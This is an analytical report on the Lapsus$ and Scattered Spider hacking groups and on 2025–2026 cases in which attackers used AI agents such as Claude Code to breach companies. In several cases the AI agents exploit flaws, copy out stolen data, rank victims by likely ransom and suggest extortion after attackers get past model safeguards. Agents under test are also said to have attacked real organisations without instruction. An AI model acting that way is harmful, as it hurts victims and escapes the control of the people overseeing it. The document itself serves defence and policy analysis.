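The owners of weak cameras and routers can do little to keep these devices out of botnets, but companies have more control over their own logins. Some of the companies that Lapsus$ and similar groups attacked kept the hackers out or limited the damage. The hackers also spoiled some of their own attacks, and police eventually caught several of the best-known hackers.

### Defences that held

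The Cyber Safety Review Board found that some of Lapsus$'s attacks failed. The most resilient organizations used strong login methods, noticed odd account activity quickly and had a response plan that their staff had practised. They either kept the intruders out or recovered quickly, with little lasting harm to their business.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. The Board contacted 12 targeted organizations. Six gave it information, four declined and two never replied. Companies that had handled an attack well also had more reason to talk about it. The Board interviewed security firms that had seen many attacks, which helps, but it gave no failure rates for any defence. The case for hardware keys, the strongest defence, depends less on these interviews because there is a clear technical reason why they work.

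### Why a hardware key defeats a fake login page

The real website can check whether a code sent by text message is correct, but not where the employee typed it. If the employee enters the code on a fake page, the attackers can copy it to the real site before it expires.

A hardware key never gives the employee anything to copy. When the employee registers the key with a website, the key creates two mathematically linked numbers for that site. The website stores one, and the other stays secret inside the key. At each login, the website sends a new random number, and the browser adds the address of the open page. The key uses its secret number to produce a signature that covers both and that only this key could have made.

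The login fails even if a fake page fools the employee. The page's address differs from the real one, if only by a single letter, and the key holds no secret to sign with for that address. If the attackers did get a signature made for their own page, the real website would reject it because it would contain the wrong address. An old signature wouldn't work either, because the next login uses a different random number.

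"Number matching" makes approval requests on a phone safer. The login screen shows a number, and the employee has to type it into the phone app instead of pressing a button. An employee who gets a request in the middle of the night can't approve it by accident, because the number is on the attacker's screen. But an attacker can still show the employee the number on a fake page or read it out over the phone. The Board called number matching an improvement for some organizations but found that hardware keys were the most resilient.

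| Second proof of identity | SIM swap | Repeated approval requests | Fake login page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | Vulnerable | Does not apply | Vulnerable |
| Approval button in an app | Resistant | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Code from an app, or number matching | Resistant | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Hardware key | Resistant | Resistant | Resistant |

None of these methods helps if the help desk will replace an employee's second proof of identity for anyone who phones with a convincing story. One company that the Board interviewed began checking employees' identities by video before such resets. A hardware key protects only the login, so a thief who copies a session token afterwards may still get in. The Board therefore recommended that companies ask for the key again before each sensitive action, such as opening a customer's record or gaining administrator rights.

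### Locked phone accounts

Extra protections kept Lapsus$ out of the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff, though the Board didn't describe them. It recommended that phone companies let every customer lock their number against SIM swaps. The lock would apply throughout a company's systems, including the tools that contractors and support staff use.

Unlike better identity checks, such a lock could stop bribed employees if the software blocks SIM swaps until the customer unlocks the number. The Board heard of shop workers who carried out swaps for as little as $500 to $1,000.

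The Board also suggested a waiting period of up to 24 hours for customers with weak proof of identity, so that the company can warn the account's owner. This would leave some honest customers without their number for up to a day. Some may lack identity documents for a good reason, such as having fled a violent partner. Phone companies had kept swaps easy partly to help customers like these.

### Detection, training and practice

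Companies can catch intruders early even if they can't keep all of them out. One company began recording the characteristics of each Slack session to detect the reuse of stolen session tokens. Another added a backup after finding that the attackers had deleted its detection software from its cloud systems. A third described an older method of catching fraudulent SIM swaps by looking for large differences between the details in the request and what was already known about the customer.

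The evidence for training is mixed. The Board pointed to a programme at the network equipment maker Cisco that taught almost 100,000 employees and contractors to recognize suspicious messages. They reported more incidents and got much better at spotting simulated attacks. Cisco published that result in 2020, but intruders still got in through an employee's account in 2022. Even if only one person in 1,000 would fall for a particular message, a workforce of that size would include about 100 such people. Training is probably more useful for getting the other employees to report the message quickly.

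Practice mattered most once the intruders were inside. Lapsus$ read victims' emails and joined their crisis calls, but companies that had already set up a separate way to communicate could work without the attackers listening. Other companies had to work out during the attack which systems they could safely switch off. The Board recommended that companies rehearse their plans, ideally every three months, and regularly test whether they can restore their backups in time.

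Many companies had also bought expensive endpoint security software, which watches individual computers for malicious programs. The Board found that it did not effectively protect employees' logins against social engineering. A caller who persuades a help desk to reset a password doesn't need to run a malicious program on a company computer, so the software has nothing to detect. It can still catch programs that steal saved passwords, but only on computers where the company has installed it. Some of the intruders started from employees' personal devices, and one victim later banned such devices from the riskiest parts of its business.

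### The hackers' own mistakes

Lapsus$ helped Microsoft stop one of the group's thefts by publicly announcing it. Microsoft said in 2022 that it was already investigating a hijacked account when the announcement appeared. The announcement made Microsoft act faster and cut the intruders off during the theft. Microsoft might have caught them anyway, but they would probably have had more time.

The groups also wasted some of their access. The Board described some attacks as smash-and-grab raids that missed more valuable data because the intruders were in a hurry. Their demands were often careless too. They asked one phone company for a "small reward/fee" to delete its data, and offered a games company's source code for a minimum of $10,000. Bad negotiating limited what the hackers earned, but it helped the victims much less, because they still had to repair their systems and deal with the leaked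 data.

Other mistakes left a trail for the police. The Board reported that some attackers used the same internet addresses and server tools against several victims, which made the attacks easier to connect. Tyler Buchanan's group made a similar mistake in its text-message campaign. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged ‘Scattered Spider’ Member Extradited to U.S.* (2025), the FBI found that many of the fake login sites had been registered with the same username and email address.

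The company that sold those web addresses found that someone had logged in to the account from a British internet connection less than a month before the campaign. Scottish police told the FBI that Buchanan had leased that connection from January to November 2022. Police searched his home and seized at least 20 devices. One held a screenshot of a conversation about dividing the proceeds of SIM swaps.

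Owen Flowers recorded the Transport for London break-in on video, and his laptop also held a screenshot of the connection. The Hacker News reports that prosecutors proved he had connected to the remote server used in the London attack and in attacks on two American health systems, which tied him to all three.

This evidence came too late to help the victims much. Police searched Buchanan's home months after his best-known wave of messages, and they found Flowers's videos only after Transport for London had shut down much of its network. Careless hackers are easier to convict, but they can do a lot of damage before anyone identifies them.

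### Arrests and sentences

The courts have now dealt with five of the best-known hackers.

| Hacker | Sentence | Earlier contact with police or courts |
|---|---|---|
| Arion Kurtaj | Indefinite hospital order, December 2023 | On police bail when he broke into Rockstar Games |
| Noah Urban | 10 years in prison, August 2025 | FBI searched his home in March 2023 |
| Thalha Jubair | Five and a half years, July 2026 | Convicted in 2023 over the Lapsus$ attack on Nvidia |
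| Owen Flowers | Five and a half years, July 2026 | Arrested in September 2024 |
| Tyler Buchanan | Six years in prison, 2026 | Police searched his home in April 2023 |

Urban was the first member of Scattered Spider to receive a prison sentence. He will spend three years under supervision after his release, according to The Hacker News. Victims who described their losses to the court included a retired firefighter and someone who had lost the money for fertility treatment. Urban's lawyer said that older accomplices had taught him, according to Claims Journal's *Scattered Spider Member Sentenced to 10 Years in String of Hacks* (2025). Buchanan was the last of the five defendants in the American case to be sentenced, according to HeadTopics' *Tyler Buchanan Jailed for Cyber Heist Linked to Scattered Spider Attacks*.

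Flowers and Jubair admitted the most serious offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act. The Crown Prosecution Service believes they are the first hackers successfully prosecuted for it. Flowers also admitted offences against the two American health systems. He had threatened to lock their computers and acknowledged in a chat that this "might kill some 90-year-old on life support".

These cases took a long time. Urban was sentenced 29 months after the FBI searched his home, and Flowers 22 months after his arrest. A hacker who is free during that time can keep hacking, and at least one did.

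### Rockstar Games and the problem of reoffending

Kurtaj was on bail when he broke into Rockstar Games in September 2022. Police had moved him to a hotel and taken away his laptop. The court heard that he carried out the attack with a streaming stick, the hotel room's television and a mobile phone. He then leaked about 90 video clips of Rockstar's unfinished game *Grand Theft Auto VI*.

Kurtaj is severely autistic, and doctors had found him unfit to stand trial. The jury therefore decided only whether he had done what prosecutors alleged, not whether he was guilty of a crime. The judge sent him to a secure hospital, where he must stay until doctors no longer consider him a danger. A mental health assessment found that he still intended to return to computer crime as soon as possible.

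Jubair also went back to hacking, attacking Transport for London after his conviction over Nvidia. US prosecutors accuse him of taking part in a scheme that lasted until September 2025, a year after the London attack. They allege that he moved about $8.4 million in cryptocurrency out of a wallet while agents were seizing it. No court has tested these claims, and the American case was still open when he was sentenced in London.

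These two cases show that neither bail nor a first conviction reliably stops a determined young hacker. But two people are too few to estimate a reoffending rate, and both are among the most prominent offenders in the scene.

The City of London Police want courts to be able to restrict a person's devices and online services according to the risk that person poses. One of the force's commanders called these proposed Cyber Crime Risk Orders a "digital prison", The Hacker News reports. They would be hard to enforce, since Kurtaj attacked Rockstar even after losing his computer. An order that made any internet use a crime could still help, because police could then detain someone before the next attack.

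### Whether arrests reduced the attacks

The FBI told the Board that it last saw Lapsus$ active in September 2022, and that arrests probably caused the group's decline. The timing partly supports this, since British police arrested a 17-year-old from Oxfordshire that month and Brazilian police arrested another suspected member in October.

But earlier arrests had not stopped the group. London police announced on March 24, 2022, that they had arrested seven people. Five days later, Lapsus$ declared that it was "back from vacation" and posted more stolen data. The group boasted less in public after the arrests, but the attacks on Uber and Rockstar came six months later. The number of arrests may have mattered less than whether police had caught the most active people and kept them in custody.

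The disappearance of the Lapsus$ name also doesn't show that the group's members stopped hacking. Nwgen Team split off from Lapsus$ in mid-2022, and Jubair went on to hack Transport for London. The Board acknowledged that others might have joined new groups or changed their name. It argued that this would still take them time, which is a benefit, even if a brief one.

Sources also disagree about whether arrests stopped Scattered Spider. The National Crime Agency says its action against Flowers and Jubair effectively halted the group, and cites Microsoft's view that the arrests seriously weakened it. SC Media's *US imprisons Scattered Spider member* describes a "momentary pause" after the arrests in Britain in 2025. In the summer of 2025, months after prosecutors had charged Urban, Buchanan and three others, the FBI and its partners issued a warning that treated the group as still active,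 TechRadar reported.

Other groups from the same scene carried on. In 2025, hackers calling themselves "Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters" stole data from dozens of major corporations and publicly extorted them, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Adam Darrah of the security firm ZeroFox told The Hacker News that groups often join forces when police put pressure on them, and that the combined group can be more dangerous.

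The number of members makes this persistence less surprising. HeadTopics gives an estimate of about 1,000 for Scattered Spider, most of them young people in Britain and the United States. That figure is very rough, since nobody can say exactly who belongs. If it is even close, the seven people sentenced in the American and London cases were less than 1 percent of the total. But police caught some unusually capable people, whose loss may have hurt the scene out of proportion to their number.

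The evidence suggests that arrests stop particular people and can break up a small group, at least for a while. They have not stopped The Com, where newcomers can learn the same methods and find new partners.

### Steering teenagers away from hacking

Arrests are also a weak threat to teenagers who expect a light punishment. In the United States, federal law sends most cases against juvenile hackers to state courts, even when the FBI investigated them. The Board suggested that Congress fund better handovers so that these cases don't get lost between the two systems. It also found that the Justice Department had only one prosecutor coordinating international operations to disrupt hackers.

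Britain and the Netherlands have tried to reach young people earlier. Britain's Cyber Choices programme teaches them about the law and legal uses for their skills, while CyberFirst offers courses and scholarships that can lead to a career in security. The Dutch programme Hack_Right works with young people who are at risk of offending or have only recently started. Police in some places also visit the homes of young suspects, whose parents may not know what their children are doing. The Board found no comparable programme in the United States at any level of government or in the private sector.

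The Board considered such programmes a cheap way to prevent crime and find future security workers, but it gave no figures on how many participants offended again, so the argument for them rests more on their low cost and sensible design than on measured results. Several of the hackers in these cases grew up in Britain, where some of this help existed. Their involvement doesn't show that the programmes fail, because teenagers who gave up hacking don't appear in court records.

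### What became of the Board's recommendations

The Board's main advice in 2023 was to replace text-message codes with logins that don't need a password. It also wanted phone companies to make SIM swaps harder, and companies to hold their suppliers to the same security standards as themselves.

The clearest official progress has been on SIM swaps. By the time the Board finished its report, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, had proposed rules requiring them to verify customers securely before moving a number. It adopted the rules in November 2023. The Board also asked for regular reports on the number of fraudulent swaps, which would be the best way to tell whether such rules work.

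Progress inside companies is harder to measure. Some of the victims the Board interviewed had already switched to hardware keys or stopped using approval buttons or text-message codes. But they had just been attacked, so they had a much stronger reason to change than most companies.

Later attacks suggest that many others have not caught up. A year after the Board's report, Flowers and Jubair got Transport for London to reset an employee's second proof of identity. In January 2026, according to The Hacker News, the security firm Mandiant was tracking a growing number of attacks in which callers sent employees to fake login pages, captured their passwords and codes, and then registered their own devices. Hardware keys would have kept the fake pages from working at companies that accepted no weaker method. These cases don't show what share of companies is still vulnerable, but attackers were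 evidently still finding enough vulnerable ones in 2026.

In January 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone serving on its advisory committees, including the Board's members. The Board was then investigating how hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American phone companies. It had previously asked Congress to establish it permanently in law and give it a limited power to demand evidence, because some Lapsus$ victims had refused to talk to it.

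## Novices who attacked with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider got what they lacked from other people by buying logins, recruiting insiders and swapping techniques on Telegram. Since 2025, some attackers have used AI agents instead. The most detailed account of such an attacker is *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, which the malware research group OALABS released in June 2026. The group had obtained more than 1,000 recorded sessions, containing everything the attacker typed and his agents did in response.

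### Fourteen companies and no known income

The researchers believe the attacker was a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. He did nearly all his hacking through Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, and made limited use of Codex, a similar agent from OpenAI. Both can write code and run commands on a computer.

Given a list of internet addresses, Claude found the services that outsiders could reach and looked up published flaws in them. It wrote code to exploit the flaws, checked that it had got in, and copied out data and logins. It then wrote a report on each victim, with an estimate of the data's value. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers' view that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical work "that the attacker appeared to lack".

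The man himself supplied the addresses and some vague instructions full of typos, one of them two words long. He had also stolen his copy of Claude from a Czech software developer, according to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*. He got into the developer's server in early February 2026 and copied the whole server to his own machine two weeks later. The logs record that break-in because Claude took part in it too. The models' safeguards blocked only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past most of those blocks.

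He took data and logins from at least 14 companies, but nothing in the logs shows that he made any money. Most of the blocked requests came when he asked how to profit from what he had stolen. But Claude eventually ranked the victims by how much ransom each might pay, in a report titled "Goldmine", and suggested extortion, selling the access or data, email fraud and outright theft. He came closest to making money with a machine that handled bitcoin payments. Its wallet held 69.71 bitcoin, worth roughly $4 million, but the file with the keys was encrypted and he couldn't open it.

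He was also bad at hiding. He ran the agents on a server he had broken into, and its owner noticed, downloaded his whole working folder and passed it to OALABS. In one session he had asked Claude to edit his résumé, which gave his full name, education and LinkedIn profile. The researchers first suspected that he had planted the résumé to mislead the police. But he later asked Claude to check one of his servers for intruders, and the list of connections included home broadband addresses in Addis Ababa.

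These logs are better evidence than a hacker's boasts or a victim's press statement, but they are less clear about how little the attacker knew. A novice would type a vague two-word instruction, but so might an expert who had found that the agent could do the rest. The résumé shows that he was careless, but a careless hacker can still be capable, as Tyler Buchanan was careless while his group stole more than $11.6 million.

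Buchanan and the man in Addis Ababa both got hold of companies' internal data. Buchanan's group knew how to use it to steal cryptocurrency. The man in Addis Ababa seems to have had no such plan and no partners to carry it out. Claude gave him a list of ideas, but he would have needed more than that to run a criminal business.

OALABS argued against making the models refuse more requests, because professional security testers ask for many of the same things as attackers, and attackers can switch to a less restrictive model. Its own researchers had run into refusals while using Claude to build a tool for reading the logs.

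### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

A firewall controls the traffic between an organization's network and the internet. Administrators often manage one through a login page, and some leave that page open to the internet. If logging in requires only a weak password, an attacker can guess it and take control of the firewall.

Early in 2026, an attacker used AI to breach more than 600 Fortinet FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* describes the attacker as a financially motivated, Russian-speaking person or small group with limited technical ability and no state backing.

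AI services wrote most of the attacker's tools, including programs to scan for firewalls, read their settings, extract logins, connect to the networks behind them and display the results. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, whose researchers discovered the campaign, said that such a collection would normally point to a well-funded team of developers, as Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026) reports. The human share of the work is harder to identify than in the Ethiopian case, because the attacker also used AI to plan and manage the campaign.

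The attacker got in through exposed login pages and weak passwords with no second authentication factor, according to Moses, whose team saw no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls (The Hacker News, 2026). In some networks, the attacker then broke into Active Directory, stole password databases and tried to reach the backup systems. TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* (2026) dates the campaign from January 11 to February 18, a span of less than six weeks.

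Insurance Journal reports that, once inside a network, the attacker mostly failed when trying anything beyond the simplest automated routes of attack. When a target had better defences, the attacker moved on to an easier one. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, concluded that the attacker's advantage came from efficiency and scale rather than deeper skill.

Mirai spread in a similar way in 2016, trying a few passwords and moving on. The AI tools let a person with little skill go further on the networks that didn't block the attack. However, Amazon counted devices, and one organization may own several, so the number of victims is probably lower than 600.

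### A hundred websites for about $5,000

In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge described a hacking campaign in which AI agents did almost all the work. Fagerland had been searching the internet for exposed copies of Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents working on a shared problem. Cairn has lawful uses, but hackers were running about two dozen of the copies he found, and he could watch their agents work.

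The busiest of these hackers was a Chinese speaker whose identity and skill nobody has established. The hacker's agents probably combined Claude Code with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They tested each site for common flaws, such as forms that let a visitor send commands to the database or upload a file the site should reject. They recorded their findings on a shared board and chose their own next steps. The hacker's instructions totaled fewer than 100 Chinese characters, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Times as *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*.

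Unlike Mirai, the agents in one intrusion could look for another way in when the first one failed. They found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched digital records for other systems connected with it. They found a control panel with a subtle flaw and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had used it.

It is unclear what the hacker took. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* says the hacker wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems, which the hacker could use later to steal money. The hacker reached some well-known companies, but apparently not the systems they most needed to protect. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hackers had entered a separate site that held only product support information.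 The engine maker Cummins was looking into a possible attack on a site that an outside supplier ran for it.

The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at just over 100. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. That is about $50 per successful break-in, or about $5 per attempt, according to The Ritz Herald's *One Hacker, $5,000, More Than 100 Breaches*. These estimates leave out servers and the hacker's own time.

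A 10 percent success rate is high when each attempt costs $5. An attacker could try 33 sites for $165 and, if the attempts are independent, would have a 97 percent chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9^33 ≈ 0.97).

The agents also worked on many sites at once. Successful break-ins took about 23 hours each, so 100 of them took 2,300 hours in total, but the campaign had been running for only about three weeks, or some 500 hours. The agents must therefore have been breaking into four or five sites at a time on average, not counting failed attempts. If they spent about 23 hours on every site, successful or not, as TechRadar reports, the average was around 55 sites at a time.

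This is one of the better-supported cases, because Reuters itself reviewed the hacker's activity and identified the victims, and two smaller businesses confirmed that the hacker had got in.

### The claim of 195 million Mexican records

Nobody has publicly identified whoever broke into Mexican government systems between December 2025 and February 2026. The Israeli startup Gambit Security uncovered the case. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) describes one hacker, but Live Science describes a small group.

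Attackers used Claude to look for weaknesses in Mexican government systems, write programs to exploit them and find ways to automate the data theft, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). SC Media puts the number of flaws at 20. Claude accounted for about 75 percent of the commands the attackers ran remotely, according to Gambit's figures in VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. The attackers also used an OpenAI model.

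This government break-in is a weak example of a novice at work, because the attacker may already have been a capable hacker. Gambit found that the attacker combined manual techniques with the automation.

Gambit says the attackers took 150 gigabytes of data from nine agencies, including 195 million taxpayer records and 15.5 million vehicle registrations. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the taxpayer records can't each belong to a different living resident, though they could include companies, people who have died, and duplicates. Even if the 150 gigabytes held nothing else, each taxpayer record would average less than 800 bytes, or a few lines of text, though compressed files could hold more. Claims Journal's looser phrase, "documents related to 195 million taxpayer records", may be closer to what happened.

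The tax authority and the electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. A breach would embarrass them, and Gambit gains from having found one, so neither side's word is enough to establish what happened. A second company, Oasis Security, supports part of Gambit's account. Its *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes the attackers' own files, which included AI logs and stolen data. These files make it hard to doubt that someone broke in with Claude's help, but the total of 195 million still depends on Gambit's count.

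### Extortion with Claude Code in 2025

Anthropic had disclosed an earlier case in August 2025, in which a criminal it did not name used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threaten them. Anthropic (2025) called the operation "sophisticated". News coverage often presented the criminal as an amateur, and Fox News' *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in cybercrime spree* cites the case as proof that one hacker with limited skills can now do a whole team's work. Anthropic's description deserves more weight because its investigators had studied his use of Claude.

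Claude scanned thousands of systems for weak points, extracted logins, gained higher-level access and wrote malicious programs disguised as trusted software. For the extortion, it sorted the stolen files to find the most damaging ones, set ransom demands according to each victim's finances, and drafted the threatening messages. The criminal directed all this and got past Claude's safeguards.

The victims included health care providers, emergency services, religious institutions and a defence contractor. The stolen data included medical and financial records, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, according to The Japan Times (2025). His demands are a poor guide to what anyone paid, as the Lapsus$ case showed. Anthropic banned his accounts.

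The account comes from the company that makes Claude. The case was embarrassing for the company, but publishing it also advertised the company's vigilance and how much its product can do.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also describes a better example of a novice, a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. He is more like the people who rented out Mirai than like Lapsus$, since his customers would do the attacking.

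### Two Japanese teenagers

On July 6, 2026, police in Tokyo arrested a 15-year-old from nearby Tokorozawa over an attack on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. He is the youngest known attacker in these cases and probably got little help from AI.

Police said the boy used ChatGPT to develop a program that automated the attack. But according to Hiru News, he said that he wrote the original code himself, found it too slow, and finished it in another programming language with ChatGPT's help. In both accounts, ChatGPT helped write a program but did not carry out the attack itself, as an agent would. The boy had found the flaw on his own by studying the traffic the service sent and received, according to The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service*.

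In November 2025, a Japanese boy's program sent false requests that cancelled 46,812 subscriptions to a streaming service, and the company temporarily suspended the service. Police arrested him eight months later. He admitted it and said he had no grudge against the company, according to *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*. There is no report that he stole anything.

In another case, police obtained a warrant for a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack on the internet café chain Kaikatsu Club. He reportedly built the attack program with help from a chatbot. Digital Watch's *Japanese high-schooler suspected of hacking net-cafe chain using AI* reports that the program sent about 7.24 million commands and may have exposed the details of 7.3 million customers. Because the two numbers are so close, the program probably requested one customer's record at a time. If so,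 an ordinary program did the repetitive work, as with Mirai, and AI only made that program easier to write.

### Flaws and passwords instead of phone calls

| Case | Attacker | Way in | Reported result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen copy of Claude | Probably a young man in Ethiopia | Published flaws | Data from at least 14 companies; no known income | His session logs |
| Firewalls | Russian speaker or small group, limited skill | Weak passwords | Over 600 devices in 55 countries | Amazon's study of the attacker's tools |
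| Company websites | Chinese speaker, skill unknown | Familiar kinds of website flaw | Over 100 of 1,200 sites; theft unclear | Exposed dashboards; some victims confirmed |
| Mexican government | Unknown person or small group | 20 flaws | 150 GB of data; two agencies deny it | Attackers' files |
| Extortion | Unnamed criminal | Scanning and extracted logins | 17 organizations threatened | Anthropic's investigation |
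| Bandai Channel | 15-year-old | Flaw he found himself | 46,812 subscriptions cancelled | Police and his admission |

In all six cases, the attackers with AI scanned the internet for systems that were already open to them. None of the cases depended on a phone call to a help desk, a SIM swap or a bribed employee. Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider sometimes used known flaws, but they mostly deceived people or bought logins.

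One likely reason is that an agent can read the description of a published flaw and write code to exploit it. People who couldn't write that code themselves used to have little use for a published flaw unless another hacker had shared working code. Agents can also fix their mistakes quickly. In an attack known as JadePuffer, an agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and carried on, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

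Language may matter too. Scattered Spider's callers were native English speakers who could imitate a particular employee's way of talking. A Russian or Chinese speaker would find that much harder, but could log in to a firewall with the right password as easily as anyone else. This is a guess from a few cases, and the evidence may also be skewed. Agents leave logs on servers, where researchers find them, while a criminal who has a chatbot write lines for a phone call may leave no such logs.

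An attacker who breaks into a forgotten product support site may get no further, whereas one who persuades a help desk to reset an administrator's login may gain control of a whole company. The Amazon case shows that an open firewall can sometimes lead to Active Directory, but none of these six attacks is known to have caused losses like those at Marks & Spencer or Transport for London. The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that an attack could start for a few thousand dollars, but it meant access to a well-defended organization's own network, so the $50 break-in is not a cheaper version of such an attack.

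The defences also differ. Installing patches, keeping login pages off the open internet, and requiring a second proof of identity on firewalls as well as on email would have helped most in these cases. A hardware key doesn't protect a website with an unpatched flaw, and a suspicious help desk worker can't stop an attacker who never calls.

### Careless attackers and missing failures

Most of these cases came to light because the attacker made a mistake. The man in Addis Ababa put his agents on a stranger's server. The Chinese-speaking hacker left a dashboard open to the internet. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes another exposed server, which recorded more than 900 successful exploits by an operation that used Claude Code to help collect logins. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, built a collection from prompt logs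 that hackers had accidentally left behind.

Hackers who run agents on properly secured machines won't appear in such a collection. If careless hackers also tend to be less skilled, these cases understate what careful hackers can do with the same tools. However, Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the collection ranged across all skill levels.

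AI companies can examine how customers use their models, so they don't have to wait for an attacker to make a mistake. This is how Anthropic was able to describe the extortion case. But companies can't watch someone who downloads a freely available model and runs it on their own computer.

Security companies also gain customers from alarming stories, and nearly everything known about these attacks comes from them. Gambit alone is the source of several of the largest claims, including the Mexican case. TVN24's Polish report *Włamał się do ponad 100 firm. Wydał na to pięć tysięcy dolarów* also credits Gambit with reporting that Russian-speaking hackers broke into seven organizations in August 2026, and that attacks on 25 companies in September exposed at least 600,000 payment cards. The August case is probably the one in OECD's *Hackers Exploit SpaceX's Cursor AI to Breach Seven Companies*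 (2026), which names the coding assistant Cursor as the tool and a Belgian chemical company among the victims. But that entry is an AI-written summary of press coverage, so it adds little independent support.

Commercial interest doesn't make the findings false. Amazon reported that the attacker it studied failed against decent defences, and OALABS reported that its attacker apparently earned nothing, though both details make the story less frightening. The details most open to exaggeration are the totals and the word "novice", which makes for a better headline.

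Only three of the six attackers can reasonably be called novices: the man in Addis Ababa, the firewall attacker and the boy in Tokorozawa, who counts because of his age, although he was skilled enough to find a flaw by himself. Novices may become harder to identify. Anthropic (2026) wrote in September that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because individuals were sustaining campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. If an amateur's attack can look like a professional's, investigators have to judge skill from other evidence, and a short instruction to an agent provides little.

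It is also hard to say how much AI added, because nobody knows what these people would have done without it, and free tools for scanning and breaking into systems existed long before. Axios reports that a lone hacker using AI finished an attack on cloud systems in 72 hours, which the security company Sygnia estimated would normally have taken weeks. The 72 hours was observed, but the estimate is a judgement about an attack that never took place. The strongest evidence that AI made a real difference is in the logs from Addis Ababa, which show the agent doing technical work that the man never showed any sign of being able to do. He used models at least one generation behind the best available at the time, so the logs don't show how much a similar person could do with newer ones.

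Counts of failed attempts are rare. One exception is the website campaign, which had a success rate of about 10 percent. Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks* summarizes another, a July 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. On a single command, an agent running a DeepSeek model chose and attacked about 460 targets. Most attempts failed. The confirmed results were data stolen from 3 devices and control of 11 other systems, or about 3 percent of the targets if all 14 were among the 460.

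The two rates can't be averaged into a general one because the targets and tools were different. Both also cover only attackers whose agents worked well enough for a researcher to notice, so they leave out people who asked an agent to break into something, got nowhere and gave up.

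## What AI agents have done with these methods in tests and by accident

Criminals' logs rarely show how often their agents failed, but researchers who test AI agents can count every attempt. They have measured how well AI can work through a long series of steps inside a company's network and how well it can talk people into things, both of which the young hackers did well. The best evidence about persistence comes from incidents in July 2026 and earlier that year, when agents being tested attacked real organizations that nobody had told them to attack.

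### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. To steal data from a protected internal database, an agent has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps include exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving from machine to machine and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

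Much of what Lapsus$ did after logging in was steal credentials and move between machines. Reverse engineering takes more technical skill than searching for stored passwords, which reportedly gave an intruder broad access at Uber.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second practice network that no model had completed before.

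With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be luck. But small gains in reliability at each step make a large difference over a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3 percent of the time would finish about 30 percent of its attempts (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30). At 98.4 percent per step, it would finish about 60 percent. Real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can retry some of them, so these figures are only illustrative.

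AISI made the attack easier than a real one. It gave the agents access to the network at the start, so they didn't have to buy a login or deceive a help desk. Nobody was defending the network, and the agents weren't penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms.

Suppose instead that each step carried a 5 percent chance of a defender noticing the agent and throwing it out. Its chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed would be 0.95^32, or about 19 percent. A model that finished 60 percent of its undefended attempts would finish about 12 percent of its defended ones. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

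The token limit may also have held the models back. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

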